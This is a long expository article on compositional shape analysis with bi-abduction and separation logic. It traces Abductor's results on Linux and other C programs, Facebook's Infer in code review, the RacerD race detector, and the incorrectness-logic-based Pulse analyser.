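The medium-sized test was a Windows driver for FireWire, a standard for connecting devices to a computer. It has about 10,000 lines of code and 121 procedures. In *Scalable Shape Analysis for Systems Code* (2008), Yang and colleagues had already analysed it with an extended version of SpaceInvader, Abductor's predecessor. SpaceInvader works from the top of a program down, so they had to write environment code to stand in for the rest of the system. This code sets up the driver's data structures and calls its routines in arbitrary order. After they fixed the faults it found, SpaceInvader proved the driver free of pointer errors.

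Abductor analysed the driver without the environment code and found consistent specifications for all 121 procedures. A specification is consistent if its precondition doesn't contradict itself.

Consistency alone is a weak test, but the procedures in the driver call one another, so if Abductor had inferred a very vague summary for a low-level procedure, it would have been unable to prove anything about that procedure's callers. The specifications of the top-level routines were also detailed. For one of them, Abductor inferred several circular lists, some containing nested lists, as the researchers expected from the earlier analysis.

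The inferred preconditions were more informative than handwritten ones about when the driver needs data from the lower-level drivers it works with. A person writing a precondition normally requires that this data always be present, to be safe. Abductor found that the driver reads it only for certain parameter values, so the other cases don't need it.

For the routine `t1394Diag_PnpRemoveDevice`, however, Abductor found a precondition so specific that it ruled out many paths through the code and would not have fitted the environment code that the researchers had written for SpaceInvader. The triple is true but doesn't cover the routine's intended use, so Calcagno and colleagues don't claim to have verified the driver as thoroughly as SpaceInvader did.

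Calcagno and colleagues also had to modify the driver slightly for the results they published in 2009, because the nodes in its lists contain pointers back to a common head node. A top-down analysis is given this fact in the precondition. Abductor works from the bottom up, so it had to consider more general cases, which its formulas couldn't describe precisely.

These results suggest that some information about a procedure's footprint is in its callers, which a compositional analysis doesn't examine. Calcagno and colleagues propose combining methods, for example by following a bottom-up analysis with a top-down pass that refines the results where necessary.

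### The Linux kernel and twelve other programs

The large programs tested whether the method scales. Abductor ran on one processor core with a limit of one second per procedure, and Calcagno and colleagues counted only the lines that the compiler actually compiled. The results were as follows, with the times rounded to minutes:

| Program | Thousand lines | Procedures | At least one consistent specification | Minutes |
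|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linux kernel 2.6.30 | 3,032 | 143,768 | 60.0% | 160 |
| Gimp 2.4.6 | 705 | 16,087 | 53.6% | 140 |
| Gtk 2.18.9 | 511 | 18,084 | 53.4% | 87 |
| Emacs 23.2 | 252 | 3,800 | 42.9% | 30 |
| Glib 2.24.0 | 236 | 6,293 | 48.0% | 54 |
| Cyrus imapd 2.3.13 | 225 | 1,654 | 68.2% | 19 |
| OpenSSL 0.9.8g | 224 | 4,982 | 67.3% | 24 |
| Bind 9.5.0 | 167 | 4,384 | 39.7% | 20 |
| Sendmail 8.14.3 | 108 | 820 | 52.4% | 7 |
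| Apache 2.2.8 | 102 | 2,032 | 52.5% | 9 |
| Mailutils 1.2 | 94 | 2,273 | 67.4% | 13 |
| OpenSSH 5.0 | 73 | 1,329 | 44.7% | 4 |
| Squid 3.1.4 | 26 | 419 | 67.1% | 2 |

The percentage for Cyrus, a mail server, is the one Calcagno and colleagues print, but their counts (1,150 of 1,654 procedures) give 69.5%.

Abductor needed no handwritten preconditions for any of these programs, and it analyzed the three million lines of Linux in under three hours. Calcagno and colleagues see "no deep reason" for this speed beyond the small size of the specifications. It also helped that Abductor could abandon a slow procedure without losing its results for the others, and that it never had to load a whole program into memory. The Linux analysis ran four times as fast on eight cores as on one.

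Calcagno and colleagues looked closely only at the results for Cyrus, because Abductor produced too much output and gave little help with interpreting it. In Cyrus, the procedure `freeentryatts` frees a list in which each element has its own inner list. It frees the inner lists by calling `freeattvalues`, whose inferred precondition describes only an inner list. Abductor applied this summary within the larger structure and inferred the nested list as the footprint of `freeentryatts`.

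The inferred preconditions involved complex data structures, such as nested lists, in only 18 Cyrus procedures, about 1% of the total. Most procedures don't walk along lists, so their specifications are simple. The percentages in the table therefore mostly reflect how well the method handles procedures that touch a few cells.

Abductor also reported 84 possible memory leaks in Cyrus, all in procedures for which it had found no specification. It reports a leak when it can't show that the program can still reach some piece of memory. A quick inspection found 19 real leaks and 26 false alarms, and left 39 undecided, so between 23% and 69% of the reports were real. Calcagno and colleagues had built Abductor to prove the absence of errors and hadn't expected it to find bugs, so they were pleased with the 19 real leaks.

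### What one consistent specification proves

A procedure counts towards the percentages if Abductor found at least one consistent specification for it. In the simplified model of C that the analysis uses, this proves that the procedure commits no pointer errors, such as following an invalid pointer or freeing the same cell twice, when it starts from a state satisfying the specification's precondition.

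But the 60% for Linux doesn't mean that 60% of the kernel's procedures are safe when the kernel calls them. Their callers may not satisfy the preconditions, and a single precondition may cover only a few of the paths through a procedure, as in the FireWire driver. A procedure that writes to a cell unless its argument is null would count as a success even if Abductor had found only the specification for a null argument, which has an empty footprint.

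A missing specification does not mean that the procedure has a bug. For example, the procedure in merge.c is safe on two proper lists. Abductor rarely ran out of time, and for most of the missing specifications it finished without finding anything useful.

The percentages also depend on the version of the tool. Calcagno and colleagues had analysed some of the same releases for the 2009 paper. Between the two papers, the percentage rose from 42.1% to 53.6% for Gimp and from 61.6% to 67.3% for OpenSSL, but fell slightly for OpenSSH, from 45.7% to 44.7%. The number of procedures that Abductor analysed in each program also changed, as did the computer. The table does not rank the programs by how well they are written.

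### Where the model departs from C

Large C programs don't meet the conditions of the soundness theorem, and Calcagno and colleagues list five caveats about their results.

Abductor ignores concurrency and analyses each procedure as if nothing else were running. In the Linux kernel, another thread may change or free a cell while a procedure is using it. The inferred footprint may still list the right cells, but the specification is safe to use only if no other thread interferes with them. O'Hearn's earlier extension of separation logic to concurrent programs gives some reason to think the sequential results carry over in certain circumstances, but Calcagno and colleagues decline to make strong claims about this.

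The second problem is unknown calls, which are calls to code that the analyser cannot see. The large programs use many C libraries, and the researchers didn't have time to write specifications for all of them. Abductor assumes that an unknown library procedure may return any value but has no side effects. If the library procedure writes to the cell at x, that cell is missing from the calling procedure's footprint, and its own callers could pass an invalid address without violating the inferred precondition. It is worse if the library procedure frees the cell, because Abductor then assumes that the cell still exists and may certify code that goes on to use it. Calcagno and colleagues say that the assumption of no side effects is sound for pointer safety in many cases, but they didn't check how many.

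A code pointer is a variable that holds the address of a procedure, so the program determines only at run time which procedure a call through it reaches. Abductor treats these calls as unknown calls too. In effect, this assumes that the called procedure works on memory separate from the caller's. That is often true of the Linux kernel and its device drivers, since a driver typically keeps its own data. It would be false if the caller walked along a list and the procedure it called on each element removed that element from the list. Calcagno and colleagues call code pointers a longstanding open problem.

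The fourth caveat is that Abductor treats array operations and pointer arithmetic as if they could produce any result. Its formulas can express that two values are equal or different, but not, for example, that an array must have at least n elements, so the footprint can't include a requirement like this. Ignoring values can also leave a procedure with no specification, as it did for merge.c. Sextl and colleagues give another example, a loop that adds up the elements of a list. After each iteration, the formula for the total refers to one more element. These references stop Abductor from merging the cells into a list segment, so the analysis never converges.

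Calcagno and colleagues suggest that one could plug in a better way of describing non-pointer values. Low-level memory operations seem harder to support. *Low-Level Bi-Abduction* (2022) argues that bi-abduction needs substantial changes to handle code that splits blocks of memory into fields of varying size, merges them again and reads their contents as a different type. Sextl and colleagues included ten programs with circular, intrusive and Linux-kernel lists in their comparison of analysers, and Abductor failed on all ten. They counted a program as a failure if the tool missed a specification for even one procedure or raised a false alarm. Despite the 60% figure, then, code in the kernel's style is among the hardest for Abductor.

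The last caveat is that Abductor analysed each file separately, because it collected the code by intercepting each call to the compiler during a build. It therefore treated calls to some procedures in other files of the same program as unknown, and left the memory those procedures used out of their callers' footprints. It also missed cycles of calls between procedures in different files.

Calcagno and colleagues reply that these problems are independent of their scientific contribution, bi-abduction and the automation it allows. Some, such as concurrency, are fundamental, and others, such as the handling of files, are straightforward to fix. They insist that "soundness has not been compromised", because any triple the analysis finds is true in a well-defined model.

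That is a fair defence of the inference, but it is less useful to someone who wants the footprint of an actual kernel procedure. For an unknown call, Abductor in effect assumes a triple in which the call needs no memory and changes none. If this triple is false, the theorem still holds but no longer applies to the caller. The inferred footprint may then be too small, with no warning in the specification. Calcagno and colleagues don't report how many of the 86,268 Linux procedures with a specification make such a call, directly or through other procedures, so it is unclear how much of the 60% depends on the assumption.

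## Infer at Facebook: inferred summaries in code review

Abductor could analyze the whole Linux kernel, but ordinary programmers had no use for its output. In 2009 Calcagno and Distefano founded a start-up, Monoidics, to develop the method further, and O'Hearn recounts that they persuaded him to join. Its product, Infer, checked C programs for memory errors. Facebook bought Monoidics in 2013, and the team brought Infer with them.

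Facebook was writing little new code in C, so the team turned to its phone apps. In *Moving Fast with Software Verification* (2015), Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues explain why they chose the apps. Facebook could correct a mistake on its website by updating its own servers, which it did twice a day anyway. A correction to a phone app reaches only the people who install the new version, and an error in one part of an app often crashes the whole app. The team started by targeting null pointer errors and resource leaks (such as a file the program never closes) on Android, and also targeted memory leaks on the iPhone.

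Facebook released Infer as open source in 2015, and Amazon, Mozilla and Spotify later adopted it. A case study for the REF, the UK's assessment of university research, describes the core engine at Facebook as "a faithful realisation" of the research on bi-abduction. Facebook's deployment therefore tested the method itself, at least in its early years.

### From a submitted change to a comment

Programmers at Facebook call a change to the code a diff. Before a diff joins the main code base, other engineers review it in a web tool called Phabricator, while automatic tests run in the background. Infer runs at this stage too, and the programmer doesn't have to start it. In 2015 the process worked like this:

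1. Every night, Infer analysed the latest version of the phone apps from scratch, which could take over four hours. It stored the specifications it inferred in a database.
2. When a programmer submitted a diff, a machine in one of Facebook's data centres started Infer on it.
3. Infer re-analysed the procedures that the diff modified and the procedures that depended on them. For calls to any other procedure, it took the stored summary from the database and solved a bi-abduction problem with it.
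4. Infer posted the errors it found as comments in Phabricator, on the lines where they occurred.

An example from OpenSSL, an encryption library, shows how a failed proof becomes a comment:

```
revtm = X509_gmtime_adj(NULL, 0);
i = revtm->length + 1;
```

The summary Infer computed for `X509_gmtime_adj` includes null as a possible return value. The second line needs a memory cell at `revtm`. If `revtm` is null, adding that cell to the precondition wouldn't help, because no caller can supply a cell at the null address. So Infer reports that `revtm` could be null at that line. The null value comes from a procedure several calls further down, and the full error trace has 61 steps. The Infer team reported 15 bugs to OpenSSL, including this one, and its developers fixed them all.

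Programmers will probably start to ignore a tool that comments on old errors in the files they change. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), Infer avoids this by analysing the code from both before and after the diff and normally reporting only new errors. It recognises an old error by a short fingerprint, computed from the type of error and the parts of the error message that don't depend on its location. Line numbers wouldn't work for this because they shift whenever someone inserts a line above the error.

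In 2015 the goal was for Infer to comment within ten minutes on average. By 2019 it took 15 to 20 minutes, including fetching and building the code and analysing the earlier version. Analysing a whole app could take more than an hour, which was too slow for code review.

### Why a stored summary stays valid

Reusing last night's summaries only makes sense if they are still true after programmers have changed other parts of the app. The summary of the list-freeing procedure from section 2, `{list(x)} free_list(x) {emp}`, stays true when somebody adds a photo cache to the app, because it describes only the list. If summaries described the whole memory, the new cache would make every summary in the database out of date.

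A summary depends on the procedure's own code and on the summaries of the procedures it calls. The time Infer saves by reusing summaries therefore depends on where in the call tree a change falls. Infer re-analyses only one procedure if a diff changes a routine that nothing else calls, but it may have to re-analyse thousands if the diff changes a utility that they all use, directly or indirectly.

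Checking each procedure on its own, as simple style checkers do, would avoid the problem but couldn't have found the OpenSSL bug. When Facebook looked at its bug fixes in 2017, more than half of those for null pointers, data races and security problems were for errors whose traces ran through several procedures.

### A list of bugs and a comment in review

The team's first attempt to get programmers to use Infer failed. They ran it every night on the whole Android code base, picked out 20 to 30 issues by hand, and assigned them to the developers who seemed best placed to resolve them. The fix rate, the share of reported issues that developers resolve, was close to zero. This surprised the team, who had thought that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms.

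They then switched Infer on in code review, and the fix rate rose to over 70%, though the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same. The slides for O'Hearn's talk *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale* call this "a stark lesson" and date it to 2014.

Facebook's developers were less surprised. They explained that a bug report about code they aren't working on forces them to stop thinking about one problem and recall another, whereas in review they are already thinking about the code. A report from a nightly list may also reach the wrong person, since the code's author may have moved to another team or left the company.

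This wasn't a controlled experiment. The first figure is based on a few dozen reports at most, and they concerned code already in the app, perhaps without causing any trouble people had noticed. That alone would make them less urgent than an error in a new diff. Still, the difference is so large that the timing of the reports probably explains much of it.

The fix rate also doesn't measure accuracy. A report in review counts as acted on if the programmer updates the diff and the report disappears, which can happen because the bug was real or because changing the line was easier than disputing the report. Programmers also leave some true reports alone. *RacerD* (Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues, 2018) gives for comparison the fix rate of another Facebook check, which looks for values that a C++ program stores and never uses. In theory that check raises no false alarms, but its fix rate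 was only 70%. If that is typical, Infer's early figure was about as high as a check in review could get.

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* makes no claims about the rates of false alarms or missed bugs. Judging every report by hand would take too long while the code keeps changing, and nobody knows how many bugs are still undiscovered.

O'Sullivan (2016) writes that Facebook's engineers were fixing over 1,000 bugs a month that Infer had found in their diffs, and by 2019 the total since 2014 had passed 100,000 issues. But by then Infer reported more than 30 types of issue, some of them violations of simple style rules, so we can't tell from the total how many bugs bi-abduction found.

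### RacerD's simpler footprints

The team had meanwhile turned Infer into a general framework, in which other analyses could store and use summaries in the same way. One of these, RacerD, looks for data races in Java code. A data race occurs when two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) access the same memory, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing makes them take turns.

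The team had planned to build a tool that would prove the absence of races. In late 2016, engineers who were about to make part of the Android News Feed multithreaded asked for help, and couldn't wait the year or more that such a tool would take. RacerD was the compromise. It uses no separation logic formulas and no bi-abduction. For each method, as Java calls its procedures, the summary is a list of memory accesses, and each entry records five things:

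- the access path, which is a variable followed by field names, such as `this.mCount`
- whether the access is a read or a write
- how many locks the thread may hold at that point (a lock is a token that only one thread can hold at a time)
- whether the access can happen outside the app's main thread
- whether the memory is "owned", meaning that no other thread can reach it.

RacerD treats owned objects rather like the allocated cells in section 2. If a method creates an object, the object is owned, and access to it can't cause a race. If the object arrives as an argument, the summary makes its ownership conditional on the caller owning it, and RacerD checks that condition when it analyses the caller.

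RacerD then compares the accesses in pairs. It reports a race if both have the same path, at least one is a write, at least one happens without a lock, at least one can happen off the main thread, and neither is to owned memory. Blackshear and colleagues illustrate this with a class in which several methods use a counter, `mCount`:

| Method | Access | Lock held | Main thread only |
|---|---|---|---|
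| A | write | yes | yes |
| B | read | no | yes |
| C | read | yes | no |
| D | write | yes | no |

Methods A, B and C are safe together because A and B run on the same thread, A and C both hold the lock, and B and C only read. If a programmer adds D, RacerD reports a race between B and D, because B reads without the lock while D may be writing on another thread.

RacerD's footprints are much cruder than the ones bi-abduction infers. They don't describe the shape of a data structure, so they contain nothing like `list(x)`. RacerD also misses races in which two different paths lead to the same memory. Bi-abduction ignores that possibility too, but its preconditions then exclude callers that pass the same cell twice. RacerD's summaries have no such restriction, so it misses the race without any warning.

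RacerD also counts locks without recording which locks they are, so it considers two accesses under different locks safe even though the locks don't exclude each other. If a method creates an object and passes it to another thread, RacerD still treats the object as owned. The team tried a more careful analysis of this case but never deployed it because it caused too many false alarms.

In exchange, the reports are fairly reliable. Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey (2019) prove in *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* that, under certain assumptions, an idealised RacerD reports only true races. They describe the result as "an under-approximation of an over-approximation". This means every reported race can happen in a simplified program that allows more behaviour than the real one, but RacerD doesn't find every race in that program.

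RacerD needed about 130 minutes to analyse the whole Facebook Android app. For more than half of the diffs in a typical week, it finished in under 12 minutes, including the time to build the code and run several other analysers. Developers resolved over 2,500 of its reports in the year to March 2018, though in many cases they only added an annotation documenting which thread the code runs on. The fix rate was about 50%. Programmers seem to leave 30% of reports unfixed even when a check is never wrong, so Blackshear and colleagues guess that the remaining 20% or so of RacerD's reports are false alarms.

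Blackshear and colleagues knew of only three races that RacerD had missed in production during the move to multithreading, and all three came from programming errors in RacerD. This surprised them, and they note that other missed races may have gone unnoticed. Chord, an older research tool, tracks when two paths lead to the same memory, and a comparison with it also suggests that RacerD loses little accuracy by not doing so. On a small program for downloading web pages, Chord raised 30 alarms, of which 6 were real. RacerD raised 9, all real, including those 6. But the researchers checked the alarms by hand for only two of the eight programs they compared.

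### Infer at Meta in 2025 and 2026

Meta, called Facebook until 2021, still develops Infer and still builds it around summaries. *Current State of the Industrial-Strength Infer Static Analysis Platform*, a keynote abstract from the verification conference VMCAI (2026), describes a "modular, compositional approach" that uses separation logic. *Compositional Static Callgraph Reachability Analysis for WhatsApp Android App Health* (Hajdu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer check that warns when code that has to be fast calls something slow, directly or through other functions. They designed it to run fast enough to give feedback on code changes. Version 1.3.0 of Infer, released in May 2026, replaces the bi-abduction checker with Pulse and keeps RacerD.

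According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), diffs still go through Phabricator, but their number is growing rapidly, and Meta is automating part of the review. The 70% fix rate came from programmers who read Infer's comments while discussing their code with colleagues, so it may not hold for changes that no person reviews. The most detailed public figures on Infer's running times and fix rates still seem to be from 2015 to 2019.

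### Procedures without a summary

These figures all concern reports, and a tool can produce useful reports even if its specifications have large gaps. Calcagno and colleagues published the share of Linux procedures for which Abductor found a specification, but Facebook has not published that share for Infer. The 2015 paper only mentions that Infer's share was changing. It also warns that soundness "does not translate to 'no bugs are missed'", because the mathematical model, like Abductor's, leaves out concurrency and calls whose target is known only at run time, both of which are common in phone apps.

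WhatsApp, which is partly written in Erlang, provides some direct evidence of gaps in Infer's summaries. *Supercharging Infer* (2024), the abstract of a talk at the programming languages conference PLDI, describes WhatsApp functions that Infer had failed to summarise. Engineers filled the gaps with summaries built from recorded runs of the program. Each added summary allowed Infer to derive 2.1 more on average, so a missing summary evidently also blocks the analysis of functions that depend on it.

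Infer does much less well on a different task outside Meta. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran three versions of it and two other analysers on 20,000 snapshots of open-source C and C++ code. Half contained a known security vulnerability, and half came from just after a fix. For every tool, the number of warnings distinguished the two halves about as well as chance. They also looked closely at the cases where a tool's score on a project had dropped most, and found that only 2 of 620 Infer findings there touched a line that the fix had changed.

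Part of the trouble was that Infer has to build a program before it can analyse it. In thousands of cases the build failed or captured no code, and the run still counted as a success with no warnings. The test also covered all kinds of security vulnerabilities, while Facebook had tuned Infer to find crashes in its own apps, in code that its own systems could build. So the result doesn't contradict the 70% fix rate, but it means an empty report from Infer is weak evidence that the code is safe.

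## Pulse: the analysis that replaced the bi-abduction checker

Separation logic can prove that code is free of memory errors, but Facebook used Infer to find memory errors, and a failed proof is weak evidence of an error. The analysis finds no specification for `cannot_verify` in section 2, for example, but the program has a bug only if f can return zero.

Infer's developers handled this with heuristics that picked which failed proofs to report, and refined them based on programmers' reactions to the reports. In *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*, Le, Raad and colleagues (2022) see a fundamental mismatch between Infer's logic and its use. The heuristics worked well in code review, but nobody had a clear formal account of why. Le and colleagues kept bi-abduction but changed the underlying logic to build a research tool called Pulse-X. A related tool, Pulse, which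 Meta developed inside Infer, later replaced the original checker.

### Triples that witness an error

The new logic, incorrectness separation logic, dates from 2020. It combines separation logic with O'Hearn's logic of under-approximation, and its triples have square brackets:

`[P] C [er: Q]`

The triple holds if, for every state in Q, some run of C starts in a state in P and ends in that state with an error. With `ok` in place of `er`, the run ends normally. P is called the presumption and Q the result.

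Zilberstein, Saliling and Silva (2024), in *Outcome Separation Logic*, compare the two kinds of triple on a program that allocates a cell with malloc and writes 1 to it without checking whether malloc returned null:

```
{emp}  x := malloc(); *x := 1  {x ↦ 1, or an error with x = null}
[emp]  x := malloc(); *x := 1  [er: x = null]
```

The Hoare triple would still be true if malloc never failed, so it doesn't prove that there is a bug. The incorrectness triple proves there is one, because it is true only if some run ends in the error.

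Enlarging the postcondition of a true Hoare triple keeps the triple true, whereas with an incorrectness triple one can shrink the result instead. A bug-finding analyser can therefore drop paths it has no time for, and what it has established about the others stays true.

The frame rule needed some repair. The ordinary description of `free(x)` has a cell at x before the call and an empty memory after it. With that description, the frame rule would let one add a second `x ↦ –` to both sides. No memory satisfies the enlarged presumption, since one cell can't be in two separate parts, but many memories satisfy the enlarged result. The triple would then include result states that the program can't reach from any state satisfying the presumption.

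Incorrectness separation logic avoids this by keeping a record of freed cells. The formula `freed(x)`, which the literature writes as a crossed-out arrow, takes up space just as `x ↦ –` does:

`[x ↦ –] free(x) [ok: freed(x)]`

Adding `x ↦ –` to both sides now makes the result impossible too. No state satisfies it, so the triple is trivially true.

The same change also handles the program from section 1 that allocates a cell and immediately frees it. Starting from an empty memory, the program ends with `x = l` and `freed(l)`, for any address l. If l was already in use, framing on its cell contradicts `freed(l)`, so x can only be one of the other addresses. The triples for the empty memory therefore now give the right answer for larger memories. It has been proved that, in this logic, a command's behaviour on the smallest memories, which contain only the cells it accesses, determines its behaviour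 on all others. This isn't always true in ordinary separation logic.

### The same inference, with the entailment reversed

Pulse-X analyses a procedure much as Abductor did. It runs through the code symbolically, solves for an anti-frame and a frame at each call, adds the anti-frame to the presumption, and carries the frame forward. The difference is in what has to entail what:

```
proving safety:   state * anti-frame  ⊢  needed * frame
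finding bugs:     needed * frame  ⊢  state * anti-frame
```

Here "needed" is the memory that the called procedure's summary starts from. The direction matters when, for example, the state before a call is `x ↦ nil`, a list with one cell, and the summary starts from `list(x)`. A proof of safety can use this summary because it covers all lists. But if the summary describes an error, the error may occur only on lists of three cells, which this caller never supplies. To find real bugs, the analysis must use only summaries whose starting states the caller can reach.

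Loops became much simpler. Section 2 showed how the old analysis abduced one cell per round of the list-freeing loop and then guessed that the pattern continued for lists of any length. Pulse-X makes no such guess. It runs the loop a limited number of times and keeps a separate triple for each length:

```
[x = nil]              free_list(x)  [ok: emp]
[x ↦ nil]              free_list(x)  [ok: freed(x)]
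[x ↦ X' * X' ↦ nil]    free_list(x)  [ok: freed(x) * freed(X')]
```

Each triple is true, and a list longer than the limit has no triple. The formulas don't need `list(x)`, and the analysis doesn't need a second phase like PostGen to remove bad guesses. Other bug-finding tools also tolerate wrong guesses. *Compositional Symbolic Execution à la Carte (Extended Version)* (2026) presents a design in which a wrong guess about the missing memory either stops the run or yields a specification that covers no states, which is useless but not false.

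Pulse-X also caps the number of paths it keeps, and Le and colleagues call this whole approach to limiting the analysis "simple-minded in the extreme". *Non-Termination Proving* (Vanegue, Villard and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pulse stops after three rounds of a loop by default, and extends Pulse to find loops and recursive calls that never end. On the paper's test programs, three rounds were enough to find 14 of the 15 bugs found with twenty. The extension also stores endless runs as a separate kind of entry in a procedure's summary, whereas Abductor's preconditions tended to leave such runs out.

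### Latent and manifest errors

Le and colleagues explain the problem of what to report with a one-line function, `deref(x) { *x = 10; }`. Its summary contains these triples:

```
[x ↦ –]      deref(x)  [ok: x ↦ 10]
[x = null]   deref(x)  [er: x = null]
[freed(x)]   deref(x)  [er: freed(x)]
```

The error triples are true, but a warning about them would only annoy the programmer. The function presumably expects a valid pointer, and almost every function that takes a pointer has triples like these.

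An error is latent if it occurs only when the caller meets certain conditions, such as passing null. It is manifest if, from every starting state, some run of the procedure ends in the error. Pulse-X reports manifest errors. It keeps latent errors in the procedure's summary but normally doesn't report them.

Suppose another function, `foo()`, calls `deref(NULL)`. The argument is null, as the triple for a null pointer requires, so the anti-frame is `emp`. The resulting triple for `foo` has the presumption `emp` and ends in an error. This presumption places no condition on `foo`'s caller, so the error is manifest and Pulse-X reports it in `foo`.

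The definition of a manifest error covers every possible starting state. An analyser can't try them all, so Pulse-X checks the formulas instead. The presumption must require no memory and put no condition on the inputs. The result must be possible, and it must not depend on particular input values or on particular addresses that malloc returned. A function that fails only if x equals 7 doesn't pass this check. A function that allocates a cell and fails if the cell's address equals x doesn't pass either, because malloc can't return that address when it is already in use.

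The check is a little too strict for a function that frees x and then writes to it, because the presumption must include a cell at x for the free to succeed. A caller that supplies the cell always gets the error on the write, so the function is wrong. Le and colleagues therefore also report errors whose presumption contains live cells but no freed ones. They also report latent memory leaks, because a leak is very rarely the caller's fault.

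By a theorem called the True Positives Property, if a procedure in a complete program has a manifest error, then either the program can never reach the procedure or some run from the main function leads to the error. The theorem justifies reporting a manifest error in a procedure even when the analyser has not seen its callers.

The theorem applies to a formal model in which the analyser can see all the code, whereas real programs call libraries whose code it may not see. Pulse-X also reasons about numbers as if they were exact fractions, while a computer's integers have a fixed size and can overflow.

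### Pulse-X on OpenSSL

Le and colleagues ran Pulse-X and the then-current version of Infer on OpenSSL 1.0.1h, an old version of the encryption library, and checked which of the reported bugs the OpenSSL developers had since fixed. Pulse-X found 306 possible errors, withheld 280 as latent and reported the other 26. The developers had fixed 19 of those 26, or 73%. Three were still unfixed, and the procedures that contained the other four no longer existed. Infer reported 80 errors, of which the developers had fixed 39, or 49%.

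Pulse-X was more selective, but Infer found twice as many of the bugs that developers fixed. Only 8 bugs were on both lists. Most of the 280 withheld errors seemed, on inspection, not to need fixing, and Pulse-X had classified all 41 of Infer's unfixed reports as latent.

Some of the withheld errors were real bugs. The function `chopup_args` allocates an array and writes to it without checking for null, but only if a counter is 0 when the function starts, which makes the error latent. OpenSSL's main function sets the counter to 0 before calling `chopup_args`, so in theory Pulse-X could have reported a manifest error there. But the call comes after 20 conditional statements and 2 loops, and Pulse-X reached its path limit before getting to the call.

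Le and colleagues then ran Pulse-X on OpenSSL 3.0.0, which was in beta at the time. They judged 15 of its 30 reports to be real bugs, 5 to be uncertain and 10 to be likely false alarms. They submitted the 15, and the maintainers accepted all of them.

One of these bugs shows why it helps to trace an error through several procedures. Pulse-X reported that a function used the result of `app_malloc` without checking for null. A maintainer replied that this was a false alarm, because `app_malloc` stops the program if it gets null. But OpenSSL contained two functions with that name, and the error trace led to the one in the test code, which didn't stop the program. The maintainer then agreed that the bug was real and fixed it.

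The study covers one library, and Le and colleagues don't claim that its accuracy figures will carry over to other code. Some further evidence comes from Meta, where Pulse adopted a slightly looser rule for manifest errors. This removed enough false alarms for Meta to switch on Pulse's null pointer checks in code review. The fix rate was over 80%, compared with 70% in Infer's early years, though the newer figure is based on only tens of bugs.

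### Calls to code that Pulse can't see

A third of the reports on OpenSSL 3.0.0 were probably false, even though the theorem seems to rule out false alarms. Le and colleagues attribute all the false alarms they encountered to unknown code.

Abductor took unknown library procedures to have no side effects. Pulse is more cautious. At an unknown call, it discards what it knows about all the memory that the program can reach from the call's arguments. The manual page for Infer's *Pulse* gives an example of each kind of mistake that can follow. In simplified form, they are:

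```
void missed_leak() {
    int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));
    if (x) library_call(x);
}

void false_alarm(int *x) {
    library_call(x);               // always stores 5 in *x
    if (*x != 5) { int *p = NULL;  *p = 42; }
}
```

In `missed_leak`, nothing frees the cell, so the program leaks memory. Pulse allows for the possibility that the library freed it, so it drops the fact that `x` was allocated and reports nothing. In `false_alarm`, the write to null never happens, because `*x` is always 5 after the call. Pulse cannot determine this, so it treats the branch as possible and reports an error.

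The rule also misses any change a library function makes to a global variable without receiving a pointer to it. Pulse treats that memory as unchanged, and the variable is missing from the caller's footprint, as it was with Abductor. However, Pulse lists the unknown functions in the procedure's summary under `skipped_calls`, so readers can see that the footprint may be incomplete. Abductor's specifications contained no such warning.

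The simplest way to remove these false alarms would be to withhold every report that involves unknown code. On OpenSSL 3.0.0, this would have removed all the false alarms that Le and colleagues observed, but also 5 of the 15 real bugs. They leave the choice between showing and withholding such reports to engineers.

The alternative is to tell the analyser what the unknown functions do. Le and colleagues had to do this for OpenSSL's own allocation function, `CRYPTO_malloc`, because it calls malloc through a pointer that the program sets at run time. With that one hint, Pulse-X worked out the summaries of all the functions built on it. *Finding Memory Leaks in C/C++ Programs via Neuro-Symbolic Augmented Static Analysis* (2026) presents MemHint, a tool that supplies such hints systematically by validating summaries of a project's own allocating and freeing functions and passing them to Pulse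 as settings. But there are many libraries, and programmers keep writing new ones.

Vanegue and colleagues had the same trouble on a larger scale. Their extension rests on a theory that permits no false alarms, but it raised 203 of them on about 50 million lines of open-source code, while finding more than 30 real bugs. They attribute the false alarms to library code that the tool doesn't analyse and starting conditions that it fails to capture. When Meta ran the part that looks for infinite recursion on changes to its own code, there were virtually no false alarms in several weeks. The theory's guarantee depends on how accurately the analyser models the surrounding code.

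### The change of product

Pulse entered Infer as an experimental check for C++, and the developers warned in the changelog that it didn't report much yet. In version 1.2 they made it the default engine for analysing memory and values and deprecated the original bi-abduction checker. They removed that checker in version 1.3.0, in May 2026, and in the release notes they directed its users to Pulse.

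The same release adds an "over-approximate join" to Pulse, which merges several possible states into one formula that covers them all. Pulse normally keeps states apart and drops some when there are too many, which is how Pulse-X missed the bug in `chopup_args`. Merging states avoids dropping them, but the merged formula may also cover states that no run reaches, so an error that follows from it may not be real. The developers say the option is meant to combine over- and under-approximate analysis, and they leave it off by default.

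### One inference for both purposes

A summary that proves safety and a summary that witnesses a bug are different things, so an organisation that wants both has to analyse its code twice. Zilberstein and colleagues designed outcome separation logic to avoid this. Its triples describe all the runs of a program together, and a new connective, ⊕, joins outcomes that must each really occur. For the malloc program, the triple is:

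`⟨ok: emp⟩ x := malloc(); *x := 1 ⟨(ok: x ↦ 1) ⊕ (er: x = null)⟩`

This covers every outcome, as a Hoare triple does, and also guarantees that the error happens. An analyser that only needs to find the bug can replace the successful outcome with ⊤, which stands for any outcomes, including none.

The choice changes the footprint. Both of the following triples are true of `nondet_example(x, y)` from section 2, which writes a 0 to one of its two cells:

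```
⟨ok: x ↦ – * y ↦ –⟩  nondet_example(x, y)  ⟨(ok: x ↦ 0 * y ↦ –) ⊕ (ok: x ↦ – * y ↦ 0)⟩
⟨ok: x ↦ –⟩          nondet_example(x, y)  ⟨(ok: x ↦ 0) ⊕ ⊤⟩
```

The triple that specifies every outcome needs both cells, but the triple that follows one branch needs only the cell at x, because ⊤ covers any outcome of the other branch, even a crash.

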